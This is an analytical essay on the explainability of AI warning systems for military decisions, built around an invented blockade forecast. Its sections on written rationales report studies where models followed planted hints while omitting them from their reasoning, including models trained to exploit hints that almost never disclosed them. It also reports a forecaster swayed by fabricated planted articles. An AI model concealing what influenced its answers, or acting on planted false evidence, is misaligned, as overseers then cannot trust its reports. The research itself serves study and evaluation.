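In the model that allows for exercises, how much each piece of evidence adds depends on the order. The surge adds 2.20 if it comes first but only 0.08 if the ferries are already known, an average of 1.14. It adds so little after the ferries because ferries without a blockade usually mean an exercise, and in an exercise the warships would be at sea anyway. The ferries add 3.00 if they come first and 0.88 after the surge, an average of 1.94.

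Both attributions are faithful, meaning that each correctly divides up its own model's score. In each, the shares add up to the whole difference in score between knowing both indicators and knowing neither. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) lists this as a guarantee of Shapley values that LIME, a rival attribution method, does not offer. But only one of the two models is right. The model behind the figures 2.20 and 3.00 counted much of the same evidence twice. An officer could not detect this error from the figures alone and would need records of how often ferries take part in exercises.

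The averaging can also mislead. If the commander already knows about the ferries, news of the surge raises the probability only from 16.8 to 17.9 percent. But a bar chart would show the surge as a substantial reason for the warning, because its 1.14 is more than a third of the total.

Shapley values also depend on the point of comparison. The calculation above compares known indicators with unknown ones. Software could instead compare the current month with one in which analysts looked for both indicators and found neither. In the model that assumes independence, the surge's Shapley value would then be 4.39 and the ferries' 3.88, which reverses their ranking even though the model and the evidence are the same.

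Many models cannot run with an input missing, so the software has to fill in plausible values. In the invented figures, warships surge in about 84 percent of the periods with ferries but in about 11 percent of all periods. Software that ignores this link between ferries and warships will mostly test the model on combinations that rarely occur. *shapr* (2025), which documents a package for calculating Shapley values, lists ten approaches to estimating them, including one that treats the inputs as independent. A commander will find an attribution hard to interpret without knowing which approach produced it.

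The number of combinations doubles with every added input. The 11 indicators in the Janes assessment of Taiwan would give 2,048 combinations, and 40 indicators would give over a trillion. Programs therefore often calculate a sample and estimate the rest, which adds error. *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) cautions that even accurate Shapley values may fail to capture causal reasoning and mislead users.

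### Similar past cases

A system can also explain a forecast by showing the past cases that most resemble the present one. It needs an archive of earlier periods, described by the same indicators, and a measure of similarity. The simplest measure counts the indicators on which two periods differ. The system outputs a short list of dates and what happened after each, which staff officers can easily discuss because they may remember the events. For a surge of ships around Taiwan, the list might include the Chinese exercises of October 2024, April 2025 and December 2025.

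A simple count treats all indicators as equally important, so a general mobilization order adds no more to the total than a hostile speech. Designers can assign weights, but then the total depends on their view of what matters.

The line on the commander's screen, that warships have left port as they did before past crises, is an explanation of this kind. It can mislead through the selection of past cases. If the list included only surges that preceded a blockade, every case would be accurate, but the commander would never learn that false alarms outnumber these surges by 11 to 1 in the invented figures. A fair list would also include surges after which nothing happened, in proportion to how often that happened.

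An archive may also contain no similar case. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from those in their training data. For example, a model that learned to find flooded buildings in aerial images of Houston might not work in Germany or Russia. In war, the other side may create such differences on purpose, and the ICRC notes that deception can quickly make training data obsolete. If a government disguised its blockade preparations as a repeat of its last exercise, the system would present that exercise as the closest match.

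Whether the list of past cases is faithful depends on how the system made the forecast. Some models average the outcomes of the nearest past cases, so the list shows the real basis of their prediction. If a neural network made the forecast and a separate search found the cases afterward, they are only illustrations, and deleting them from the search archive would not change the forecast.

### Counterfactuals

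A counterfactual explanation states how the output would change if the input were different, as in "without the ferries the score would be 4.6 percent." To produce one, a program changes one or more inputs, runs the model again and reports the new result. It may also search for the smallest change that would have prevented the alert.

In the invented example, an alert goes out above 10 percent. The model that allows for exercises gives 17.9 percent for a surge with ferries. For a surge without ferries it gives 4.6 percent, too low for an alert. If the ferries are requisitioned but the warships are still in port, it gives 10.8 percent, just enough for one. Whether this model alerts the commander therefore depends on the ferries, but the line on the screen mentions only the warships.

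The wording of a counterfactual can be ambiguous. The answer is 4.6 percent if "without the ferries" means that analysts looked for ferries and found none, but 8.3 percent if it means that nobody has reported on the ferries either way. A designer has to choose one meaning and tell the user which.

A program that changes inputs freely can also create cases that could never occur, such as field hospitals at the coast when no military vehicle has left its base. The model will still score such a case, but analysts learn little from the score about how the model behaves in realistic situations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tried an earlier method on breast-cancer records and got medically inconsistent records, so they switched to pairs of real records that differ in at most two features.

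### Written rationales

A written rationale is a language model's prose explanation of its answer. The model receives a question, usually with news articles or intelligence reports retrieved by a search, and generates text one word or word fragment at a time. Many current models first generate long step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then a shorter text for the user. Some systems add citations to the retrieved documents.

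Written rationales can cover evidence that is hard to quantify, such as a change in diplomatic language, and officers can read them without training in statistics. But this procedure does not guarantee that the stated reasons are the ones that influenced the forecast.

### How researchers test faithfulness

In a removal test, researchers delete the inputs an explanation names and check whether the output changes, or delete all the other inputs and check whether it stays the same. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025) describes both versions. Suppose the model that allows for exercises has produced its invented score of 17.9 percent, and the explanation names only the surge. Deleting the surge lowers the score to 16.8 percent, and keeping only the surge lowers it to 8.3 percent. This explanation does badly on both versions, while one that named only the ferries would do well.

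Removal tests can give misleading results when evidence is duplicated. If two reports describe the same ferries, deleting only one may leave the forecast unchanged even though the model relied on both. Testers have to delete such reports together.

Researchers also add a hint that should not affect the answer, such as a note that a professor favors option C, and compare the model's answers with and without it. If the model switches to C without mentioning the professor in its reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that influenced the answer. The advantage of this test is that the researchers know what caused the change.

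Stability tests change something that should not matter, such as the wording of the question, and check whether the output and the reasons stay the same. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that the calibration of forecasts was stable under changes of wording for most of the language models it tested, but this result concerns probabilities rather than reasons. Stable reasons can still be unfaithful, since a model that cites ship movements in every warning would pass easily even if those movements did not affect its prediction.

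Researchers can also alter the model's written reasoning. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), someone with five apples buys three more, and the researchers change the three to seven in a reasoning step. The model may carry the error forward and reach 12, identify and correct it, or continue with eight without acknowledging the change. In the last case, the written step probably played no part in the calculation.

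All these tests are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, that each test rests on its own assumptions, and that results vary with the task and the model. Validating the tests is still an open problem.

### Results for written rationales

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes the best-known early experiment, from 2023, in which Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 prompts with the answer options reordered to favor a particular choice. The models often picked the favored option but never mentioned the ordering in their reasoning. When the favored option was wrong, they wrote detailed arguments for it, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Both models are long obsolete, but the experiment's design became standard.

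In 2025, Anthropic applied this method to two newer models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, which are reasoning models trained to write long chains of thought. It planted six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's about 39 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the study also found that models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time.

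Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers have published the weights. He ran 498 questions with no hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to a wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. The model switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 runs. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint's role in 69.7 percent of these. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models.

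Models acknowledged a hint from a supposedly leaked answer key 79.4 percent of the time, a hint giving a Stanford professor's opinion 53.9 percent of the time, and a hint about their own earlier answer 35.5 percent of the time. A headquarters prompt that includes the commander's view of the rival's intentions would resemble the professor hint.

Young also counted keywords related to the hints. They appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but in only 28.6 percent of the final answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned hints in 93 percent of its chains of thought and in none of its final answers. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap this large suggests that an officer who sees only the final answer may miss influences that appear in the chain of thought.

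These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, nearly twice Anthropic's. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment and that the model may have changed. With a second set of automated judges, the overall rate was 82.6 percent instead of 69.7, and for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 98.9 and 68.3 percent. Young did not have people label a sample to check which method was more accurate.

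Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test may count an incomplete rationale as a false one, since a rationale condenses a vast computation into a few sentences. Their hint tests on three small models classed at least 80 percent of the rationales as unfaithful. When they replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots, the answer changed more than 20 percent of the time in many settings, which means that the reasoning had affected the answer even though it omitted the hint.

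They also had the models answer each question repeatedly. With 16 attempts, one model had a nearly 90 percent chance of mentioning the professor at least once. Extra attempts hardly increased the chance of a mention when the hint was in the question's metadata or in visual marks beside the options. The objection is therefore stronger for hints that a model sometimes mentions than for those it almost never mentions. A commander normally reads one rationale, not 16, so an omission matters whether researchers call it unfaithful or incomplete.

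Mayne and colleagues tested whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do next. They studied 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs. Five other AI models saw the answer to the first case and predicted the answer to the second, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

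normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rose from 70 to 79 percent, the gain would be 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30 percent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 percent. A model's own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanations contain information about how it decides.

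But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue and kill four men, or make it swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it made the car swerve, though a reader relying on the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue again. The study's cases were yes-or-no questions with a short list of features, much simpler than a forecast based on dozens of conflicting reports.

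### Removing and planting evidence in forecasts

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) applied such tests to forecasts of real events by Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model that answers questions about the future from retrieved news articles. The researchers work for Eternis, which built the forecaster, and Goodfire, which develops methods for examining the insides of models, so both companies have an interest in the results.

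The removal experiment used 354 questions, deleting one article at a time and running each version three times. It compared the average probability and the reasoning with those from the full set of articles. Of 1,303 deletions, 460 moved the forecast by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those 460, or 23 percent, the reasoning changed no more than it did between repeated runs of the same prompt. The size of the change in the forecast was only weakly related to the size of the change in the reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match.

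The 23 percent estimate is uncertain. The researchers measured changes in reasoning by comparing words and character sequences, so a decisive change to a single sentence could be hard to distinguish from random differences in wording. They also ran each version only three times, so some of the shifts in probability may be due to chance. Even so, the result shows why a citation list is weak evidence of what influenced a forecast.

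In the planting experiment, another AI model wrote one misleading article for each of 489 questions. The forecaster followed the article and cited it for 81.2 percent of the questions, and mentioned it without following it for 14.7 percent. For 12 questions (2.5 percent), the forecast moved but none of the three runs mentioned the article. The reasoning therefore mostly disclosed the influence of the false evidence, but the forecaster accepted almost any plausible article regardless of quality. This is a serious weakness in military use, because an adversary may plant false reports.

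A citation lets a user check a fact. If a warning cites a port authority's notice about requisitioned ferries, an officer can open the notice and confirm the date and the number of ships. But the officer cannot tell from the notice whether it moved the forecast from 8 percent to 18 or the model added it to a forecast it would have made anyway. To find out, someone has to remove the notice and run the model again. Even an accurate explanation of how the model used a source does not show that the source is true. In the planting experiment, a rationale could correctly identify the article on which the forecast rested even though the article was fabricated.

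Sarfati and colleagues also tested how much the reasoning contributed to the forecast. They had a larger version of the forecaster, with 32 billion parameters, answer without writing any reasoning. On 67 percent of the main test questions, it gave the same answer that it most often gave after reasoning, with nearly the same stated confidence. Reasoning improved accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. For most of these questions, then, the model did not arrive at its answer through the written steps. A rationale written after the answer is mostly settled can still name the right evidence, because the articles were in the prompt from the start.

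### Research on models' internal representations

All the tests described so far change a model's input, or the text it writes, and observe what comes out. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as examining the internal computations that produce the output. A neural network passes information through a series of layers, each of which turns it into a new set of numbers called activations. Researchers can record these numbers, look for patterns in them and alter them to see whether the answer changes.

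One common tool is the probe, a small program that learns to read a particular piece of information from a model's activations without changing the model. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment in which probes read a model's activations before it had written any reasoning. The probes predicted whether the model would use a planted hint, and they performed as well as an AI monitor that read the entire chain of thought.

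Other researchers look inside the model for links between its reasoning and its answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) identifies internal features the two share, removes them and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. A large drop suggests that the reasoning and the answer depend on the same information. In the Gemma models, the link weakened in the early and middle layers and recovered toward the end, while in the Qwen models it stayed stable throughout. A finding about one model may therefore not hold for the model that replaces it.

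In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translate the activations at each layer into words as the model writes its reasoning. They train a second program on these translations to recognize where the reasoning becomes unfaithful. The translations are themselves explanations that need testing, since they can lose or distort information.

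Sarfati and colleagues trained a probe to estimate, from a model's activations, whether its news-based forecasts would turn out to be correct. The model was overconfident when it wrote down its probabilities. Answers to which it assigned 93 percent were correct 70 percent of the time, and those to which it assigned 75 percent were correct 44 percent of the time. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 9.3 percentage points for the written probabilities and 4.4 for the probe's estimates.

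The probe also responded to changes in evidence that the reasoning did not reflect. Its estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast in 83.6 percent of cases across both experiments, and in 78.5 percent of the 107 removal cases where the reasoning had stayed the same. An operator could use such a probe to flag forecasts whose reasoning needs a closer look. The probe would not show how the model had interpreted the evidence, such as whether it had treated the ferries as troop transports or as part of an exercise.

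This is the closest published work to a blockade warning, but it is not a close match. The models were much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and the questions covered general news. On a set of questions drawn from Al Jazeera's reporting, which differed from the training questions, the probe's average gap grew to 14 percentage points, compared with 17.8 for the written probabilities. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which customers using a commercial model over a network normally do not have. Training them takes many questions with known answers. The researchers used 3,945 for two other models in the study, and no armed force has a comparable number of past blockades.

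## What an explanation can and cannot justify

Even if the commander's system has passed every test of faithfulness, and reports of warships and ferries did produce its blockade warning, the commander still doesn't know whether to send the fleet. That decision depends on five claims: that the model relied on these reports, that the reports are true, that they favor a blockade over the alternatives, that the stated probability is sound, and that a particular response is warranted. A faithful explanation establishes only the first claim, so the commander needs other evidence for the rest.

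### Five claims behind one warning

A convincing explanation is not enough to establish even which inputs the model used. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) points out that infinitely many explanations can account for one decision, just as infinitely many functions can pass through one data point, but only one matches the process that produced the decision. An explanation that cites the ships may fit every past warning even if the model responded only to radio traffic, so testers delete reports and run the model again to see whether its warning changes.

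To confirm that the inputs are true, officers have to look at the original images or at sources the system did not use. They also need to know where each report came from. A port authority's notice, a newspaper article and an analyst's summary look like three independent reports, but the article and the summary may both repeat the notice. A rival can also requisition real ferries as a bluff to frighten its neighbor. The reports about the ferries will then be correct, so checking them will not reveal the bluff.

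True reports are evidence of a blockade only if they are more likely before a blockade than before anything else the rival may be planning. In the invented example, a surge of warships is nine times as likely before a blockade as at other times. But a large exercise nearly always involves a surge too, so the surge hardly helps to tell a blockade from an exercise. Ferries help a little more, since they accompany 60 percent of blockades and 25 percent of exercise surges. Officers would learn more from signs such as relief crews or a rotation of supply ships, which a navy needs for a blockade lasting months but not for a week of drills.

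*Fighting with Data* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes a search of this kind in a hypothetical case. A model flags a group of armored vehicles as too spread out for defense and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suggest that the formation may be a feint or may protect something valuable, such as air defenses. They then look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit each possibility.

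A probability can be wrong even when the reports behind it are true and relevant. The model that counted overlapping evidence twice gave 64.5 percent, and the corrected model gave 17.9 percent from the same reports. Support for a probability comes from a defensible base rate, a check for overlapping indicators and a record of earlier forecasts. Pfaff argues that such records help least when a system predicts enemy intent, because nobody can check the answer in advance and people may still dispute it afterward. An operator can look at a picture to check whether software has correctly labeled a tank, but a forecast of 17.9 percent is compatible with the event happening or not happening.

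A model can also get good results by learning the wrong pattern. Pfaff retells a well-known case in which an image classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. A warning model could likewise score well for years by learning the schedule of naval exercises.

Whether a response is warranted depends on the harm it would do, what it would achieve, and the law, which restricts the use of force against an attack that has not yet happened.

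### Troop movements as a reason

Troop movements are strong evidence of what a government can do and weaker evidence of what it has decided to do. The same vehicles may be there to attack, to train or to extract concessions. Pfaff borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. More data can help to solve a puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, because it has a right answer, but a mystery, such as an enemy's intent, may stay uncertain however much data analysts collect.

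Russia built up forces near Ukraine twice within a year. In March and April 2021 it moved roughly 100,000 troops to the border and Crimea, by Ukrainian and European estimates. On April 22 Defense Minister Sergei Shoigu declared the exercises a success and ordered the units back to their bases, although some left heavy equipment behind. A second build-up began that autumn. Russia again said its troops were there for exercises, and in mid-February 2022 it announced that some units were going home, but it invaded on February 24.

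A warning that cited troops near the border would have had the same explanation for both build-ups. Other evidence distinguished the second. By February 2022 US officials estimated the force at up to 190,000. Units from Russia's far east had arrived in Belarus, within reach of Kyiv, and US officials reported that Russia had moved blood supplies toward Ukraine, which an exercise would hardly require. The American and British governments also had intelligence about Russian plans, and they warned publicly of an invasion.

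French intelligence could also see the troops. General Thierry Burkhard, then France's chief of defense staff, said in March 2022 that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would take too heavy a toll on Russia and that Russia had other options. French and American analysts largely agreed about Russia's capability but disagreed about its intent.

The spring warning is also hard to score because a forecast made in April 2021 would have been wrong if it predicted an invasion within 30 days but right if it predicted one within a year. The equipment that stayed behind may have been an early sign of the invasion.

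Even analysts who correctly expect a war can be wrong about its target. In Middle East Forum's *The Hormuz Crisis Was Hiding in Plain Sight*, the historian Amatzia Baram recalls arguing in 1979, based on Iraqi media, that Saddam Hussein was preparing his people for war with Iran. Israeli intelligence officers, working from limited classified reports, believed he meant to attack Israel. On the day Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Baram writes, the head of Israeli military intelligence counted hardware and units and predicted an Iraqi victory within four days, but the war lasted eight years. Baram turned out to be right in this dispute, so his account may flatter him, but the invasion and the length of the war are matters of record.

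Egypt used exercises to make its troop movements uninformative. During 1973 its army repeatedly called up reservists, trained near the Suez Canal and sent the reservists home. Israel partly mobilized during an alarm that spring, and no attack followed. When Egyptian forces gathered again around October 1, officially for an exercise, Israeli military intelligence could explain the buildup as another exercise and judged war improbable. Egypt and Syria attacked on October 6.

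Israeli analysts also had a theory that President Anwar Sadat of Egypt would not go to war until he had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel. Good intelligence had once supported this theory, but in late 1972 Sadat decided to fight a limited war without those weapons. The analysts kept interpreting his army's movements as if he were still waiting for them.

Bluffing and concealment both weaken an indicator. A government that bluffs sends warships to sea more often when no blockade is coming, while one that hides its preparations makes a visible surge less common before a real blockade. If the rival in the invented example concealed the surge before half of its blockades, the probability of a blockade after a visible surge would fall from 8.3 to 4.3 percent, and the probability without a visible surge would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. A model cannot learn to account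 for such a tactic from past data until the rival has used it and analysts have noticed.

### Historical patterns as a reason

An explanation that mentions "past crises" depends on which past cases someone chose to count. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an archive holds 12 surges of warships and that one was followed by a blockade, a rate of 8.3 percent. In four of the 12, including the one before the blockade, coast guard ships also boarded merchant vessels, so the rate among those four is 25 percent. Five of the 12 happened under the rival's present government, and none of those was followed by a blockade, so the rate among those five is zero.

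All three figures summarize the archive correctly. The narrower groups may resemble the present more closely, but they contain so few cases that the percentages mean little. One case in four is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 80 percent. Before relying on the pattern, a commander would need to see the full list of cases, the rule for including them and the results under other reasonable rules. The commander would also need to know whether analysts chose the rule before the warning appeared, because afterward they can usually find a group of cases that supports the warning.

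Sometimes there are no past cases. About a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz, and nobody had fully closed it until 2026, when Iran did so after the United States and Israel attacked on February 28. Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* reports that energy experts considered a full closure in two major planning exercises, in 2007 and 2022, but declined to model it. Sam Ori, who worked on the 2007 exercise at the nonprofit SAFE, recalls that participants found the idea alarmist and not credible. Landon Derentz, who served on the 2022 task force led by members of the International Energy Agency, says the group declined because a closure had never happened and the response would have gone beyond what the agency could coordinate.

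As with the base rate for blockades, the absence of any earlier closure was only weak evidence that one was improbable. Even 40 years without a closure are compatible with an annual probability as high as 7 percent. The difficulty of coordinating a response was a reason to plan for a closure, because it showed how large the loss would be, but it was not evidence about the probability.

This was a failure of human planning assumptions, not of AI, and its extent is disputed. The agency told Axios that it had long considered a closed strait in its emergency planning, including in 2019. Derentz added that the 2022 exercise covered only how well countries could respond with existing oil reserves. Armed forces had modeled conflict around the strait extensively, but usually separately from energy planners. A statistical model trained on the same history would have had no closures to learn from either.

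Conditions had also changed since the earlier exercise. Daniel Yergin, an energy expert who took part, notes that it predated drones and that a cheap drone can now do enormous damage to a large tanker. In the 2007 scenario, a smaller disruption pushed oil to $165 a barrel after a year, while about two months into the actual closure the price had recently reached $126.

An adversary may also change conditions on purpose after seeing how its opponent responds to its moves. In 1973, Egypt could watch how Israel reacted to each alarm. A navy that holds frequent drills can see which ones cause the opposing fleet to deploy, then plan its real operation to resemble a drill that did not.

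### From a probability to a decision

A simple rule for acting on a probability comes from weather forecasting. A fruit grower can pay a cost C to protect the trees from frost or risk a loss L if frost comes. Protection costs C whatever the weather, and doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the probability of frost. Protecting the trees therefore pays if

p > C / L

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a blockade would cause a loss of 10 units, and that sending the fleet would prevent the whole loss but use up 3 units. The threshold for sending it is then a 30 percent chance of a blockade. At 64.5 percent, waiting has an expected loss of 6.45 units, so the commander should send the fleet. At 17.9 percent, the expected loss is only 1.79 units, so the fleet should stay in port. Both percentages come from the same warships and ferries, so the commander could read the same line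 of explanation under either one, even though they call for opposite decisions.

The threshold for alerting the commander in the earlier example was only 10 percent, because reading an alert takes far fewer resources than sending a fleet. A warning at 17.9 percent is therefore worth the commander's attention, even though it doesn't justify sending the fleet. But uncertainty about the base rate alone means the corrected probability could be anywhere from 2.1 to 40 percent, a range that includes the 30 percent threshold for sailing.

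More reconnaissance may then be the best response. If it could establish in time, and with certainty, whether a blockade was coming, the commander would use the fleet only when it was needed. With a 17.9 percent chance of a blockade, the expected loss would drop from 1.79 units to 0.54, so the reconnaissance would be worth up to 1.25 units. Real reconnaissance takes time and leaves some doubt, so it is worth less.

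The threshold also depends on how much of the loss the fleet can prevent. If it prevented only half, the threshold would rise to 60 percent. If it prevented 40 percent, the threshold would be 75 percent, and neither estimate would justify sailing. An explanation of why the model expects a blockade contains no information about the fleet's effectiveness.

### Warnings that change their own outcome

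The rule works for frost because covering the trees doesn't affect the weather. A rival government, however, may see the fleet sail and change its plans. The commander therefore needs two probabilities: p₀, the probability of a blockade if the fleet stays in port, and p₁, the probability if it sails. Suppose a blockade would do the same damage in either case. Staying then costs p₀ × L on average, and sailing costs C + p₁ × L. Sailing pays if

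p₀ − p₁ > C / L

With the invented costs, sending the fleet is justified only if it lowers the probability of a blockade by more than 30 percentage points. A drop from 64.5 to 20 percent would be enough, but a drop to 40 percent would not, because that is only 24.5 points. If the probability starts at 17.9 percent, it cannot fall by 30 points, so deterrence alone cannot justify sending the fleet. If the rival mistakes the fleet for an attacking force, sending it may even make a blockade more likely.

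The rival may also have a warning system, which would show the commander's fleet as warships leaving port. If the rival responded by sending out more ships, the commander's system would count them as further evidence of a blockade. Each side could take the other's precautions as proof that its own warning was right.

Iran's decisions about closing the Strait of Hormuz may show how an attacker's choices can change the outcome. During the 12-day war of June 2025, Iran's parliament voted to close the strait, but the strait stayed open. Writing for the Middle East Forum, Baram attributes this restraint to the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In 2026 the United States and Israel killed Khamenei on the first day of their attack, and Iran closed the strait. Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi said in July 2026 that Iran had agreed from the beginning to close it if the supreme leader became a target.

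If Araghchi's statement is true, the choice of target helped cause the closure, and the precedent of June 2025 was misleading because Khamenei had survived that war. But Araghchi has an interest in presenting the closure as a planned response to an assassination, and Baram treats the statement as unconfirmed. Baram's own interpretation, which is only one historian's, is that the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military organization, no longer had a respected cleric who could take the blame for restraint.

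Warnings that change the outcome are difficult to score. Suppose the system gives a 64.5 percent chance of a blockade, the fleet sails and no blockade follows. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get for answering 50 percent. The warning may have been false, or it may have prevented the blockade. Israel's partial mobilization in the spring of 1973 is similarly ambiguous, because Egypt may not have planned to attack then or may have postponed the attack. If a warning instead provokes a blockade, the system's score improves.

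Developers can ask for a separate forecast for each possible response, such as sending the fleet or keeping it in port, although AI systems have been worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary ones. In a given crisis, only the forecast for the response actually chosen can be checked.

### The dispute over requiring explainability

Some organizations want to require explainability in military AI. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, recommends that developers design decision-support systems so that users can challenge an output and understand how inputs led to it, how much weight the data received and how current the data are. The ICRC also proposes binding bans on some autonomous weapons, including those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what effects they will have. Human Rights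 Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) goes further and calls for explainability, predictability, reliability and traceability in all systems.

The law of war requires a commander to distinguish military targets from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage and take precautions such as verifying the target. In the Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, argues that a commander cannot make these judgments honestly and reasonably without knowing what information led the system to its output. He criticizes a US-led political declaration of 2023 for asking only that the methods, data and documentation behind military AI be transparent and auditable. His argument is strongest for attacks on particular targets. Sending a fleet toward an island is not in itself an attack,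 so these rules do not settle whether a blockade warning needs an explanation.

There is also a practical case for explanation. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) warns that a lack of explainability makes failures harder to diagnose, and treats explainability as one way to control some risks. In the blockade example, an officer who sees separate contributions from ships and ferries, rather than only "64.5 percent", can ask whether those contributions overlap.

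Wood (2026) argues in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that trust doesn't require transparency. If a system behaved as intended in very many different tests, people could reasonably consider it capable and reliable without understanding how it works, much as soldiers trust military dogs and one another. He thinks explanations help only if users already trust them, and that reasons users find wrong or misleading may do more harm than giving none. He still expects explainable AI to reduce some risks.

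This argument suits systems that people can test many times. Engineers can fire hundreds of practice missiles at an interceptor and count how many it hits, but they cannot stage hundreds of blockades to test a warning system. They could check whether the system counts ships correctly and still know little about how reliably it predicts a government's decision.

Hill and Blair (2025) argue in *Alien Oracles* that the best strategies may be beyond explanation. They expect an AI's most creative plans to be the hardest for commanders to understand. Their examples include a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake, and Ulysses S. Grant's 1863 campaign against Vicksburg, in which he cut loose from his supply lines although his subordinate William Tecumseh Sherman predicted defeat. They warn that an explanation simple enough for the commander to follow may have little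 to do with how the AI arrived at its plan.

One proposal is to have several independently developed AIs work on the same problem and compare their answers, as artillery units do with separately calculated firing data. A recommendation would reach the commander if the AIs agreed, and people would investigate any disagreement.

The comparison with Go is weak for predictions about governments. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play itself millions of times, but nobody can replay a rival's decision to blockade an island. Pfaff replies that Grant's move may have been a gamble under political pressure, and that neither Grant nor Sherman had an independent way to judge its chances. A commander who receives a baffling plan from an AI would have the same difficulty. Pfaff proposes judging how well the combination of people, tools and data fits its environment, including whether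 it helps users form plausible hypotheses and learn from feedback. This may improve a system's design, but a commander can't use it to check whether the 17.9 percent figure is right.

Agreement among AIs is good evidence only if they do not make the same errors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three models warns before 90 percent of blockades and also in 10 percent of the periods without one, and that the base rate of blockades is 1 percent. A warning from all three implies an 88 percent chance of a blockade if their errors are independent, but only 8.3 percent, the same as a warning from one model, if they always make the same errors. Hill and Blair suggest using different algorithms or training data, but the models would still have to learn from much the same short history of blockades. Their proposal to investigate disagreements is sounder, because a disagreement shows that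 at least one model is wrong.

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to debating military AI as a single thing, because a criticism of one type of system may not apply to another. They consider errors and automation bias especially serious in software that recommends targets, because people may hand over decisions about whom to kill. For weapons that operate on their own only in the last stretch of an attack, they think the main problems are reliability, predictability and targeting mistakes.

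One product can combine machine learning with rules set by its users. Wood and colleagues describe Palantir's MetaConstellation, which uses machine learning to recognize objects in images and, according to the company, notifies users when conditions they have set are met. An officer can understand a rule such as "alert me when 20 warships are at sea" by reading it, but cannot understand the network that counts the ships that way. Testing the network's counts against labeled photographs may be more useful than an explanation of them. A prediction of intent cannot be tested this way, so officers have more need to see the evidence and assumptions behind it.

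Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that commanders should not deploy an opaque system unless it clearly improves results or saves effort. Explainability can help a commander decide what limits to place on a system, but it cannot replace the commander's judgment, which they describe as a resource that runs down with fatigue and overload.

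In Wood and Rebera's example, an adversary is mobilizing on a large scale but has not declared hostilities. The commander can handle the present threats but expects to be overwhelmed if another front opens. Wood and Rebera would allow her to hand some of the analysis to an opaque system if she would otherwise make worse decisions on everything else. But an overloaded commander is less able to notice when the system is wrong. They would have her turn first to simpler, predictable software and to subordinates with time to spare.

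## How explanations change what people decide

An explanation improves a commander's decisions only if it helps the commander act on sound warnings and reject unsound ones. An explanation that makes every warning more convincing will do harm whenever the warning is wrong. Researchers study this by giving people computer advice, sometimes with reasons, and recording how they use it. Most participants have been civilians, but a few recent studies used soldiers and officer cadets.

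### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means following automated advice more than its reliability warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting it more than its reliability warrants. Each makes a different error more common:

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Error, more common with algorithm aversion |
| Advice is wrong | Error, more common with automation bias | Correct rejection |

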